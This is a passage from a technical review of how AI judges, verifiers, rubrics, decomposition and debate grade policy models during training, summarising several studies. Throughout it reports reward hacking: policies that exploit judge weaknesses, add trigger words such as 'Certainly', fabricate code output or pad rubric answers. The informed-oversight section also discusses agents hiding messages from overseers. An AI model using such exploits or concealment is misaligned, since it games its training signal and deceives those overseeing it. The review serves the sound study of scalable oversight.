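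| Training judge | Agreement with the gold judge | Gold judge's marks for the policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14B direct | 87.8 | Fell as the policies hacked the reward |
| 14B direct, with rubrics | 89.7 | Fell in a similar way |
| 4B reasoning, reinforcement learning only | 85.1 | Fell in a similar way |
| 4B reasoning, with the gold judge's working | 85.9 | Rose to a high level |
| 8B reasoning, reinforcement learning only | 86.0 | Fell in a similar way |
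| 8B reasoning, low effort | 79.9 | Showed more severe hacking than at medium effort |
| 8B reasoning, medium effort | 86.0 | Better than at low effort, below high effort on average |
| 8B reasoning, high effort | 89.3 | Rose to a high level |

The high marks do not show that the policies did good work, because they came from outputs that misled the gold judge too.

This makes the advantage of the reasoning judges hard to interpret. The direct judges apparently had weaknesses that the gold judge did not share, so the gold judge's scores fell when a policy exploited those weaknesses. A judge that had learned to reason like the gold judge may also have learned its weaknesses, and a policy that found one would then score well with both. In that case, the experiment partly shows how closely the small judges resembled the large one. Liu and colleagues suggest instead that detailed supervision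 of the judging process can be critical. Both explanations may be true, and telling them apart would require ratings from another source, such as people.

The favourable runs also relied on a much larger model's scores and reasoning, so they would not have answered the circularity objection even if the policies had really improved.

### When direct judges train better policies

Raychev and colleagues got the opposite ranking in creative writing. For their gold judge, they trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories, using readers' votes to show which story in each pair was more popular. The gold judge answered directly and agreed with the votes on 79% of new pairs. They used its verdicts on other pairs to train direct and reasoning judges of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters.

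These judges trained policies of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, again with reasoning switched off. The policy wrote two stories for each prompt, the judge picked the better one, and the update made that story more likely relative to the other. The main runs lasted about 460 steps.

The reasoning judges were more accurate on a fixed test set at every size, but policies trained with the direct judges reached a higher peak in seven of eight matched settings. The peaks are measured in Elo ratings, calculated from the gold judge's comparisons of the policies' stories. The direct judges' average lead at the peak was 126 points, which corresponds to winning about two thirds of the comparisons. In five settings, the 95% interval for the lead was entirely above zero. The reasoning judges led only with the smallest policy, and that difference was within the margin of error.

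Increasing the size of the direct judge kept raising the policy's peak score, even when the judge was bigger than the policy. A 4-billion-parameter policy peaked at 1,488 points with a direct judge of its own size, 1,549 with an 8-billion-parameter judge and 1,719 with a 14-billion-parameter one. Among reasoning judges, the 8-billion-parameter one gave a slightly higher peak than the 14-billion-parameter one.

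The effect of policy size fits the idea of a shrinking lead. With a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, the two smallest policies were still near their best at the end of training, while the 4-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 320 and the 8-billion-parameter one around step 130. Raychev and colleagues suggest that larger policies may exploit a judge's weaknesses sooner, though they did not test this. With a direct judge of the same size, the largest policy improved until step 450 and reached the highest peak in the comparison.

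It isn't clear that the direct judges produced better stories. A larger Qwen3 judge compared 80 pairs of stories from the best points of both kinds of run and preferred the story from the direct judge's policy in 42. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the direct judge's best policy opened with the same line.

### Why the two studies disagree

| | Liu and colleagues | Raychev and colleagues |
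|---|---|---|
| Task | General instructions | Short stories |
| Gold judge | gpt-oss-120b, which reasons | Qwen3-32B trained on Reddit votes, which answers directly |
| How the reasoning judges learned | From the gold judge's working and marks | From the gold judge's verdicts alone |
| Judge sizes | 1.7B to 14B | 0.6B to 14B |
| Policy sizes | 4B to 8B | 0.6B to 8B |
| Training length | Up to 1,200 steps | About 460 steps |
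| Measure | Marks from 0 to 9 | Elo ratings from comparisons |
| Better trainer | Reasoning judges | Direct judges in 7 of 8 settings |

Model size does not explain the disagreement, because both studies used 4-billion-parameter judges on policies of 4 and 8 billion parameters. The form of the verdict does not explain it either, because Liu and colleagues also tried judges that compared two responses, and the reasoning version again led to higher scores from the gold judge.

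The training of the reasoning judges is a more likely cause. Raychev and colleagues' gold judge produced no reasoning for the smaller judges to imitate. They tried imitating the reasoning of an ordinary Qwen3-32B model, but a 4-billion-parameter judge trained this way was only 64.7% accurate, compared with 83.2% from reinforcement learning. Their reasoning judges therefore resembled the ones that Liu and colleagues had trained by reinforcement learning alone, which also led to hacking. The studies agree that a judge that learns to reason only from the correctness of its verdicts can be accurate and still work poorly for training other models.

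Another possible cause is the choice of gold judge. A gold judge that reasoned favoured policies from reasoning judges, while one that answered directly favoured policies from direct judges. Raychev and colleagues say that their direct judges and gold judge may share preferences inherited from their starting models, which would inflate the direct judges' advantage.

Training length may also matter, since the late rise in Liu and colleagues' experiment came after at least 700 steps. But steps in the two studies aren't equivalent, and the late rise wasn't evidence of better outputs. Neither study had people rate the policies' outputs, so neither shows which kind of judge a developer should use.

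### How hard to push an imperfect judge

*Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (Halder and Pehlevan, 2026) mathematically models what happens when a judge picks from an increasing number of samples. The model leaves out the judge's reasoning and any training of the policy, but it shows how the judge's quality determines how much selection is useful.

In the model, the policy's answer to a question is a number *y* from a normal distribution, and the right answer is μ<sub>T</sub>. The judge prefers answers near its own target μ<sub>R</sub>, and its score is

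*r*(*y*) = −(*y* − μ<sub>R</sub>)².

The policy generates *k* answers, and the system picks one with probability proportional to e<sup>*r*/*T*</sup>, where *r* is the answer's score. The temperature *T* controls how strictly the choice follows the score. At *T* = 0, the system always picks the answer with the highest score.

If the judge's target is exactly right and *T* = 0, the average squared error falls in proportion to 1/*k*² when the number of answers, *k*, is large, so doubling *k* cuts the error to a quarter. If the target is far enough off, there can be a best number of answers, and choosing from more than that makes the result worse.

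Suppose a policy estimates the percentage fall in deaths in the drug trial, and the true figure is 30. Its estimates have a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 5, and a flawed judge gives higher scores to estimates closer to 40. A single estimate has an average squared error of 125. With 30 estimates to choose from, the judge selects one of the highest, which is usually close to 30, and the average squared error drops to about 6. As the number of estimates grows further, the selected one approaches 40 and the squared error approaches 100. The judge initially reduces the error because its bias towards high estimates offsets the policy's bias towards low ones.

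Longer reasoning helps in this model only if it moves the judge's target closer to the truth. If the judge repeats a misreading throughout its reasoning, μ<sub>R</sub> doesn't change. A developer can also follow a flawed judge less strictly by raising the temperature *T*, and Halder and Pehlevan show that there can be a best *T* as well as a best *k*. They found both in small tests on grade-school maths with an older Llama model and a weak judge. With a judge close to ideal, the error fell almost steadily as *k* grew.

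### Extra checking that trains the next verifier

In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) used extra compute to keep their grader, which they call a verifier, ahead of the policy. The policy wrote mathematical proofs in ordinary language, where a correct final answer does not guarantee correct reasoning and a program cannot check each step.

The process began with human labels. Shao and colleagues collected 17,503 competition problems and had an earlier DeepSeek model write proofs. Mathematical experts then scored a random sample of the proofs, giving 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for one with minor errors or omissions, and 0 for one with a fatal flaw. The researchers do not say how many proofs the experts scored. They used reinforcement learning to train the verifier to write an analysis of a proof and then match the experts' score.

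The verifier could still earn this reward by giving a flawed proof the right score while citing a flaw that didn't exist. The experts therefore scored some of the verifier's analyses too, and the researchers used these scores to train a meta-verifier, which checks whether the reported flaws exist and justify the score. Adding the meta-verifier's verdict to the reward raised the average quality of the analyses from 0.85 to 0.96, as scored by the meta-verifier itself. The accuracy of the verifier's scores stayed the same, so a test of the scores alone would not have shown the change.

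The policy then learned to write proofs that the verifier scored highly. As it improved, the remaining flaws in its proofs became harder to find in one reading. To label the new proofs, the researchers ran the verifier many times on each one and had the meta-verifier check every analysis that reported a flaw. If enough confirmed analyses gave the lowest score the proof received, that score became the label. If no reported flaw survived the check, the proof got full marks. The researchers discarded unclear cases or sent them to the experts. They trained the next verifier on these labels, and in the last two rounds the procedure replaced human annotation entirely.

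It can succeed where a majority vote would fail. Suppose each reading has a 10% chance of finding a certain flaw. A majority of 64 readings would almost certainly approve the proof. But the chance that at least one reading finds the flaw is

1 − 0.9<sup>64</sup> ≈ 99.9%.

The meta-verifier then only has to confirm a flaw that the verifier has reported, which is easier than finding one. Extra readings don't help if the verifier never notices the flaw. The proof then gets full marks, and the next verifier learns to accept it.

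The results are more convincing than those of Liu and colleagues because experts graded the final proofs. The final model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, using a heavy search that started from 64 candidate proofs per problem and 64 analyses of each proof. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition. The proofs of the fully solved problems had passed all 64 checks, so the experts' grades matched the verifier's on these problems.

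The last two rounds matter most to the circularity objection, because a verifier given more compute replaced the people who had labelled proofs. But the verifier and the meta-verifier had both learned from experts, and experts also checked the quality of the automatic labels. Shao and colleagues report that these labels agreed well with expert judgment, but they don't give a figure or show how well the policy would have done without the last two rounds. So the experiment shows that extra compute can extend human labelling to harder proofs, but it doesn't show how far, or whether the process could have started without human labels.

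### Why test accuracy is a poor guide to training

In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the direct judge with rubrics agreed with the gold judge slightly more than the best reasoning judge did, yet policies hacked it. Raychev and colleagues found a similar problem within a single judge's training run. Their 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge was 79.2% accurate after 250 steps and 82.3% accurate after 300, but the 250-step version trained a better policy, as scored by the gold judge. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, cites experiments in which reward models of similar accuracy produced markedly different policies.

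A test set is fixed, but training changes the outputs a policy produces. Suppose a judge gives full marks to any summary containing the phrase "adjusted for all known confounders". If the phrase appears in one test summary in a thousand, this flaw can lower the judge's measured accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points. Once the policy learns to use the phrase every time, the judge gives full marks to every summary, good or bad.

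*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) isolated this effect by training models on decimal arithmetic with an exact checker and then adding errors to the checker. Moderate random errors slowed learning but had little effect on final performance. The effect was similar when the checker consistently rejected right answers in a certain format, because the policy learned to avoid that format. Consistently accepting wrong answers was more dangerous. When the checker accepted anything containing the word "Certainly", the policy mostly kept its correct working and added the word, and progress stalled. When the word was "python", the policy wrote code, made up its output, and could barely do the task by the end. Gupta and Joshi give the final accuracies as 85.6% with the exact checker, 64.3% with "Certainly" and 0.6% with "python".

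The error rate at the start of training did not predict these outcomes. In another of Egashira and colleagues' tests, a checker that accepted near misses on both sides of the right answer only stalled progress, while one that accepted them asymmetrically led to collapse, even though it made fewer errors. The outcome depends on whether the policy produces the exploitable output often enough to learn from it, how much more reward it then gets, and whether the new behavior interferes with the task.

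A judge's accuracy is still a rough guide to whether it will improve a policy. Gupta and Joshi describe one study in which judges that were at most 81% accurate left a policy worse than it started, while judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. For a closer estimate, they recommend measuring the judge's errors on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training, which requires gold labels both times.

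Developers can also train the judge on exploits they have already found. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi cite, this cut the average number of wrong answers accepted during training from 655 to 42 and prevented all eight collapses that the researchers had seen with the original judge. A new search then found other exploits that fooled the improved judges 9% to 31% of the time.

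## Breaking the grading task into parts

A judge that grades a long document in a single call has to find every claim, check each one and weigh the results together, and it can overlook some claims or results however long it reasons. Decomposition gives each piece of the work to a separate call.

Suppose the policy writes a forty-page report on the drug, drawing on twelve trials. One call lists the report's claims, say 300 of them. For each claim, another call finds the relevant passage in the cited trial, and another decides whether the passage supports the claim. The call that checks "the drug cut deaths by 70%" sees only that sentence and the trial's table of deaths, so its task is little more than division. Further calls check the inferences, such as whether the recommended dose follows from the claims about side effects. A final step combines the verdicts into one mark.

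A person or model still has to choose the questions and decide how to combine the answers. The questions may not cover whether the report left out a thirteenth trial in which the drug failed. And counting supported claims would give a high score to a report with 294 out of 300, even if one of the six unsupported claims was the dose for children.

### Learning from decompositions

Christiano and colleagues built a training algorithm around decomposition in 2018. As before, X is the agent in training and H breaks questions down. Four processes run in parallel:

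1. H answers sampled questions with X's help. H puts a subquestion to X, reads the reply, asks another, and gives a final answer after a fixed number of these. The system records every decision H makes.
2. A second model, H′, learns from the records to predict H's subquestions and final answers.
3. H′ takes H's place and answers many more questions with X's help.
4. X learns to give those answers directly, without subquestions.

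X starts by answering at random, so at first H can correctly answer only the questions that need no help. X learns to copy those answers and can then help H answer slightly harder questions, and the process repeats. The researchers tested this process on five toy tasks.

| Task | Question for X | How H splits it | Calls to H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where does an item end up after up to 63 identical shuffles? | Ask about half the shuffles, then about the other half | 7,000 |
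| Sequential assignments | What is the value of a variable in a list of definitions? | Evaluate the two variables that define it, then look up the result | 6,000 |
| Union find | What label belongs to the group of linked points containing this one? | Find a point on the way to the label, then ask about that point | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | How far apart are two points in a network? | Find the first point on the route, then ask for the distance from there | 24,000 |
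| Wildcard search | What do a function's values add up to over all inputs that match a pattern? | Fill the first blank with 0, then with 1, and add the answers | 10,000 |

X learned all five tasks almost as fast as a model trained on the correct answers, though it used about twice the computation per question. Training X took at most 24,000 calls to H, while the other model needed tens of millions of labelled examples.

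This is a real gain in the sense used here, because X's error against the correct answers fell although X never trained on them. But much outside knowledge entered through H, a program the researchers wrote by hand for each task. When H needed a basic fact, such as where a single shuffle moves an item, it received the correct answer instead of asking X. H also returned a question mark when X's replies were inconsistent, which kept some bad answers out of the training data. Together, the look-ups and the rules for splitting questions determined the right answers, and X had to learn to compute them quickly, so all of X's errors were effort-limited. Christiano and colleagues say these experiments provide no evidence about whether people can decompose interesting real tasks.

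### Errors in a chain of steps

When one answer feeds into the next, small error rates add up. If each of ten steps is right 95% of the time, the whole chain is right with probability 0.95<sup>10</sup>, or about 60%. A majority vote over three independent calls raises the accuracy of each step to

0.95³ + 3 × 0.95² × 0.05 ≈ 99.3%,

and the accuracy of the chain to about 93%.

If the three calls always err together, the chain's accuracy stays at 60%. If only half of the errors are shared, so that every call is wrong on 2.5% of steps, three votes raise the chain's accuracy to about 76%, and adding more votes cannot raise it above 78%. Errors matter less when the checks are separate. A grader that is 95% accurate on 300 unconnected claims gets about 15 of them wrong, which may barely change the report's mark. Compounding does the most harm when a report's conclusion rests on a long argument.

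The most impressive result for decomposition comes from Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2<sup>20</sup> − 1 moves, just over a million. Each move came from a separate call to GPT-4.1 mini, a small model by 2025 standards. Each call received only the previous move, the current position and the strategy, and returned the next move and the new position.

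For each move, the system kept sampling until one answer led every other by *k* votes. If a call is right with probability *p* and all the wrong votes go to a single rival, the chance of finishing *s* steps without an error is

(1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)<sup>*k*</sup>)<sup>−*s*</sup>.

With *p* = 0.999 and a million steps, a lead of one vote leaves practically no chance of success, a lead of two gives about 35%, and a lead of three gives 99.9%. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. Meyerson and colleagues used a lead of three and completed the puzzle without a mistake.

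The puzzle suits this method unusually well. Everything that matters for a move fits in a few lines, every step is the same kind, and exactly one answer is right, so a program can count the votes. The errors were also close to independent. In two runs over the same 10,000 sampled steps, the model never got the same step wrong twice. The researchers supplied the strategy, although it was the one models most often suggested when asked. They tested only whether the model could carry out a plan, which they distinguish from having the insight to find one.

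Even here, one step took 18 votes to settle. Some responses mistook the bottom disk on a peg for the top one and so chose an illegal move. They described the resulting position differently, which split their votes between two wrong answers. If the system had counted only the moves, those votes would have gone to the same answer.

Meyerson and colleagues also tried letting the model choose the decomposition. They used some model calls to propose ways to split a multiplication into two smaller problems and others to vote on the proposals, then repeated this on the smaller problems. The system solved every test problem with five-digit numbers and about 95% of those with six-digit numbers. So a model can sometimes find a good decomposition itself, at least for a task whose standard method is taught in school.

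### Whether all thinking divides

Yudkowsky doubted that important intellectual work can be divided this way. He imagined agents who know only arithmetic in the morning, can understand algebra by evening, and are then shut down. He asked Christiano how any arrangement of such agents could invent Hessian-free optimisation, a method of training neural networks that uses information about how the slope of the error changes. He chose this example because no everyday metaphor would let someone without calculus use the idea in a design. He suspected that the agents could succeed only by carrying out the steps of a larger program that none of them understood. Their good judgment would then be no protection, because they could apply it only to what they understood.

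Christiano had raised much the same difficulty himself with the example of a relativity textbook written by people who have never encountered calculus. He thought the most interesting obstacle was a concept slightly too complicated for any one worker, and that ordinary methods of collaboration mostly fail to address it. He suggested studying it by asking how people might quickly evaluate an expert's argument. He thought evaluating an argument was probably only superficially easier than producing one, because a group that can evaluate arguments will find it much easier to construct them. If he is right, dividing up the grading of a difficult report may be nearly as hard as dividing up the writing.

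He replied to Yudkowsky that they disagreed about a fact, whether cognitive work decomposes, and should settle it with experiments on simple tasks where their intuitions differed. The 2018 paper also sets a low bar for success, since ten calls that together do 10% better than one call already provide a useful training signal. The calls can run one after another, which suits work that people could not easily do in parallel. X can also drop the decomposition and learn shortcuts that treat the problem as a whole.

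Current models can already do calculus, so Yudkowsky's example no longer describes them. His broader worry still applies to any work whose quality depends on something that isn't visible in any single model call.

### Books and other long inputs

*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) reports an early test of decomposition on a real task, summarising novels. A fixed algorithm cut each book into chunks. A GPT-3 model summarised the chunks, then groups of summaries, and so on until one summary covered the book. People wrote example summaries and compared the model's attempts at every level, so the method depended heavily on human labels. Without decomposition, each label would have cost more than fifty times as much, because the labeller would have had to read the whole book.

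Readers of the full books gave over 5% of the best model's summaries a score of 6 out of 7, but on average rated its summaries well below those written by people. Scores for whole books were also lower than those for any individual subtask, since errors at each level carried over into the next. Labellers judged a summary only against the text the model had been given, so a higher-level summary could get full marks even if it repeated a mistake from a lower-level one.

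The model misread a passage of *Pride and Prejudice* in which a man asks for the heroine's hand. It reported a marriage proposal because it saw only a chunk of the chapter, and the rest makes clear that he wants a dance. More context can fix such a mistake. Wu and colleagues also describe a harder case, in which small details throughout a book suggest growing love or resentment. Each detail is too minor to appear in a chapter summary, so the theme is lost from the final summary even if every intermediate summary is good.

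Models can now read far more text at once and choose how to divide it. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) stores the input as a variable in a Python session, where the model writes code to inspect it, cut it up and call a model on the pieces. On one test that requires comparing nearly all pairs of entries in a long list, GPT-5 alone scored 0.1 out of 100. It scored 43.9 with the Python session but no calls to other models, 58.0 with one level of calls to the smaller GPT-5 mini, and 76.0 with up to three levels. The calls to a weaker model helped, but the increase from 0.1 to 43.9 came from how the system handled text and ran code.

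Deeper recursion did not help every model. Qwen3-Coder's score on questions about large code repositories fell from 66 without recursive calls to 44 with three levels of them. It often made syntax errors, and the calls it launched had the same problem. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026), a reproduction with two other models, also reports redundant calls and wrongly formatted outputs at greater depth.

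Zhang and colleagues tested the choice of subquestions more directly on long reasoning problems made of interdependent parts. They ran GPT-5.2 alone, with recursive calls, and with both recursive calls and hints about how to break the problems down. The table shows the percentage of problems solved.

| Subject | Alone | With calls | With calls and hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 26.0 | 5.6 | 32.0 |
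| Chemistry | 37.0 | 50.0 | 52.0 |
| Computer science | 40.4 | 11.0 | 46.0 |
| Logic | 53.6 | 86.7 | 99.0 |
| Chess | 36.6 | 93.0 | 99.0 |
| Overall | 38.7 | 50.6 | 65.6 |

In mathematics and computer science, the model did much worse when it had to organise the calls itself, but with hints it did better than it did alone. The hints contained no answers, but they gave the model outside information about how to reach them. Some of the large gains in logic and chess may come from running code, which can apply the rules exactly. These tests measure answering, so they are relevant to grading only because a grader also has to plan its checks.

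### Rubrics

The most common form of decomposition in grading is the rubric. The judge decides whether an answer meets each of *K* criteria, giving *s*<sub>k</sub> = 1 if it does and 0 if not, and a formula combines the verdicts. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) gives the usual one,

*R* = Σ *w*<sub>k</sub>*s*<sub>k</sub> / Σ *w*<sub>k</sub>,

where *w*<sub>k</sub> is the weight of criterion *k*. Liu and colleagues' experiment already showed that a policy can hack a direct judge equipped with rubrics. Two later studies help to explain how.

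Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical and science questions. One set of runs used GPT-4o mini as the judge and another used the more accurate gpt-oss-120b. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then checked the verdicts against the same rubrics. At regular intervals, the researchers took the criteria that the judge newly marked as satisfied and measured the share that all three checkers rejected. With the weaker judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions, while with the stronger one it stayed between 15% and 21%.

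In about a third of the bad verdicts, a criterion required two things and the judge accepted an answer that met only one. Splitting such criteria further might remove some of these errors. In other cases, the judge gave credit for something the answer only implied, or for a related but different statement. Both judges made these kinds of mistakes in nearly the same proportions, although the weaker one made about seven times as many. This pattern looks more like a common weakness of the method than a quirk of one model.

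Mahmoud and colleagues also found a problem that better judging did not solve. Even when the policy was trained with the stronger judge, strong models that used the rubric preferred its answers, while strong models without a rubric preferred the original model's. The trained policy's answers were more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. Most of the gains were on criteria that check whether something is present. A policy can satisfy more of these by adding material, and the rubric does not penalise a false or useless addition unless a criterion covers it.

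*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes much of the damage to combining rubric scores in a weighted sum. After training this way, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 32.1 on detailed medical rubrics, up from 26.6. But its score on separate criteria written by physicians, which mostly concern whether the answer gets the main decision right, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When told only that a baby had a fever, the trained model wrote more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria.

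The researchers then edited the untrained model's answers to see how the reward changed. Naming a specific item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the key advice lowered it by only 0.9. Under a weighted sum, a reminder to drink water can add as much to the reward as a correct decision to send the patient to hospital, and the reminder is far easier to learn.

One remedy is to put related criteria into groups and give credit only when an answer meets every criterion in the group. If *p*<sub>i</sub> is the chance of meeting criterion *i*, and the criteria are independent, a small increase in *p*<sub>i</sub> raises the expected reward at the rate

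(*W*<sub>g</sub>/*W*) × Π *p*<sub>j</sub>, multiplying over the other criteria *j* in the group,

where *W*<sub>g</sub> is the group's weight and *W* the total. Take a rubric of 30 equally weighted criteria in groups of three. If the policy meets each of the other two criteria in a group 20% of the time, improving on the third earns about an eighth of what it would under a simple sum. If the policy always meets the other two, it earns three times as much. The policy therefore gains most by completing a group.

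Grouping the criteria without rewording them recovered about a third of the lost score on the physicians' criteria. Having the judge score the whole list at once recovered nearly 40%, so undoing part of the decomposition worked at least as well as refining it. The full method also rewrites each group as a single description and adds conditions that cancel the group's credit, such as delaying urgent care. It raised the score on the physicians' criteria to 36.8, still far below the untrained model's 54.1. On writing tasks, however, judges without a rubric almost always preferred the policy trained with the ordinary sum, so the harm was not universal.

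*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* blames the formula, while Mahmoud and colleagues blame gaps in the rubric, and the evidence supports both. Changing only the formula recovered some of the loss, but a formula cannot penalise a needless test if no criterion mentions it. Both studies used rubrics prepared in advance and another company's model as the judge, rather than having the policy grade itself. Even with this outside help, decomposition left room for reward hacking.

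### Who writes the questions

If the model also writes the rubric, it may leave out the same things that its answers neglect. *RubricBench* (2026) compares rubrics written by models with rubrics written by people, and shows that models often miss the unstated rules that experts consider most important. When an instruction was impossible to satisfy, such as "handle all cases", people wrote criteria about feasibility and honesty, while a model wrote mostly about the form of the answer. The best automatic method recovered 53.8% of the human criteria, and it started from general criteria that people had selected.

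A poor rubric can be worse than none. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes a test in which simple model-written rubrics lowered GPT-4o's judging accuracy from 55.6% to 42.9%. In another test, replacing model-written rubrics with human ones raised the accuracy of leading models by 27% on average. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) derived rubrics for writing from human examples, and the method needed both good examples and a strong judge. The rubrics favoured the best human papers over GPT-5.6's by 1.39 points but the weakest human papers by only 0.37, and a weak judge could not use them to tell expert writing from a model's.

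*SoK* (2026), a review of methods for grading legal answers, suggests that persuasiveness and the weighing of considerations may be hard to capture with criteria fixed in advance. Combining the answers to subquestions can also require value judgments. In an example from Christiano and colleagues, separate calls estimate the cost, usefulness and risks of a proposed transit system, but someone still has to decide which risks are acceptable.

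For the drug report, decomposition should remove many effort-limited errors, such as skipping a table or losing track of a claim, but not a misreading that every call shares. It can also introduce errors that a single reading might avoid. The grader may reach three hundred correct verdicts and still give a high mark to a report that omits the failed trial, or to one whose careful minor claims outweigh a dangerous dose. A long argument can also be wrong even if checking each step separately reveals no flaw.

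A statistician who audits only the 300 verdicts would rate this grader nearly perfect. To find the omission, the statistician has to judge the whole report without the grader's list of questions.

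## Debate and critique

A statistician who judges a whole report can still miss something that the policy found while writing it. Suppose a drug cut deaths by 30% in the first year of a trial but by almost nothing over the full two years. The policy reads the tables for both periods but reports only the first-year result. Every sentence of its summary is true, so a grader that checks each sentence finds no fault. Even a more capable grader might not look at the two-year table.

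Christiano required the overseer to be better informed than the agent about what counts as good. Arbital's *Informed oversight*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, explains that a smarter overseer can still fall short of this, because while choosing an output, the agent may have had thoughts that the overseer never has. In one example, an agent solves a sudoku with many possible solutions and hands in only part of its solution. The overseer can solve the puzzle too, but most of its solutions differ from the agent's, so it can't tell whether the part it received belongs to a complete solution.

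The sudoku agent can prove its case by showing the rest of the grid, but other cases have no such proof. If the overseer wants pictures of cats without hidden messages, an agent that hid a message could reveal it, but an agent that hid nothing has no short way to show this. A comment on the entry generalizes that for some kinds of output, a short proof can show that an output is bad but not that it is good. The overseer then needs a way to elicit arguments against an output.

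Debate rewards a second copy of the policy for finding faults in the first copy's output. The critic is rewarded when the judge marks the summary down, so it has a reason to look for the two-year table. It has the policy's abilities but not all of its information, because it usually sees the finished answer without the private reasoning behind it. If the policy encrypts a message in a picture, neither the grader nor a critic without the key can read it. Debate therefore covers the faults that a model of equal ability could find from the output and its sources, if it had a reason to search.

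### Adversarial debate and cooperative discussion

Researchers use "debate" for two procedures. In adversarial debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018 as a way to train models, two models argue before a judge in a zero-sum game. In cooperative discussion, often called multi-agent debate, several copies of a model answer a question, read one another's answers, revise their own and then vote. No copy is rewarded for finding a fault in another's answer.

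In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) separated the effect of discussion from the effect of voting. They ran five copies of a model on seven benchmarks. The table gives average accuracy when each copy could read all the others' answers.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One copy | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Vote of five copies, no discussion | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Two rounds of discussion, then a vote | 73.8% | 69.3% |
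| Five rounds of discussion, then a vote | 70.5% | 67.6% |

Other arrangements, such as letting each copy read only some of the answers, also scored lower on average than the plain vote. The models tested were small and from 2024, but the theorem Choi and colleagues offer as an explanation does not depend on model size.

The theorem treats each copy's beliefs like an urn of balls, each labelled with a possible answer. The chance that the copy gives an answer equals that answer's share of the balls. After each round, the copy adds one ball for every answer it has read. Let *S* be the number of balls in the urn, *p* the share labelled with the correct answer and *n* the number of answers read. If the copies being read have the same average belief *p* in the correct answer, then *np* of the new balls will be correct on average, and the expected new share is

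(*Sp* + *np*)/(*S* + *n*) = *p*.

A martingale is a sequence whose expected next value always equals its current value. For example, if 3 of 10 balls are correct and the copy reads five answers, it adds five balls, of which 1.5 are correct on average. That gives 4.5 correct balls out of 15, which is still 30%. A particular discussion may move towards the truth or away from it, but the expected share of correct balls does not change. The measured accuracy of individual copies also stayed roughly flat from round to round.

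The same model may explain why a vote after discussion can be worse than a vote before it. The copies have all read the same answers, so their errors become more correlated and the panel has fewer effective votes.

The result depends on the strong simplification that the urn counts answers and ignores arguments. A copy adds one ball whether it reads a proof of its own mistake or an unexplained guess. The theorem therefore shows that seeing other copies' answers does not help on average, but leaves open whether seeing their reasons would.

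### What makes discussion informative

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Self-Debate*, add reasons to the model. After reading the discussion, a copy also adds *m* balls according to its own critique of what it has read. Let δ be the expected number of correct balls among these, minus *mp*, the number it would add if the critique only repeated its current belief. With *w* as the weight the copy gives to each of the *n* answers it reads, its expected belief in the correct answer becomes

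*p* + δ/(*S* + *m* + *wn*).

If the urn has 3 correct balls out of 10, with *m* = 5, *n* = 5 and *w* = 1, and on average 2.5 of the critique's five balls are correct, then δ is 1 and the expected belief rises from 30% to 35%. If the critique supports a common misconception, δ is negative and discussion makes the copy worse. Later rounds have less effect because the urn already holds more balls.

Debate and critique both depend on whether a model's critiques are accurate. Liu, Chen and colleagues trained Qwen models to critique pairs of their own conflicting solutions, and the models became better at discussing maths problems. But the reward for each critique was based on the problem's known answer, so the training used outside information.

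Confidence can play the same role. In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had each copy score its confidence in its answer from 0 to 10, and proved that beliefs drift towards the truth if more confident answers are right more often. They too trained the scores on whether the answers were correct. Their other method needs no labels. It draws ten answers and starts the discussion with the five that differ most, which raised the share of questions with at least one correct starting answer from 79% to 91% for a Qwen model. But a correct starting answer doesn't ensure that the copies will choose it. With this method alone, the model beat a plain vote on grade-school maths (92.0% to 90.8%) but did worse on a broad test of knowledge (74.3% to 76.4%).

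Choi and colleagues measured how much a perfect signal of correctness could add. They used the gold answers to stop any copy from changing an answer once it was correct, which raised Qwen's average accuracy after five rounds from about 71% to 83%. When they instead had copies favour the majority answer, which doesn't require gold answers, the average never exceeded 76.3%, just below the 76.9% from a vote without discussion.

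Yoa, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate*, try to break the symmetry between copies by letting one leader consult the others only when it is unsure. Their theorem gives the minimum gain as the product of three numbers: how often the leader is unsure, how often a consulted copy then has a correct answer, and how much such an answer helps. They assume that the last two are positive, which is what critics and defenders of amplification disagree about. A developer would need gold labels to measure those two.

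### Training with an adversarial critic

Adversarial debate gives the critic a reason to say something the judge doesn't already believe. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence so far that this helps in training. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition maths, with a smaller, fixed model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, as the judge. The judge could solve about 66% of the problems itself. The trained model started slightly below that level but soon passed it, so a weaker model was grading a stronger one for most of the training.

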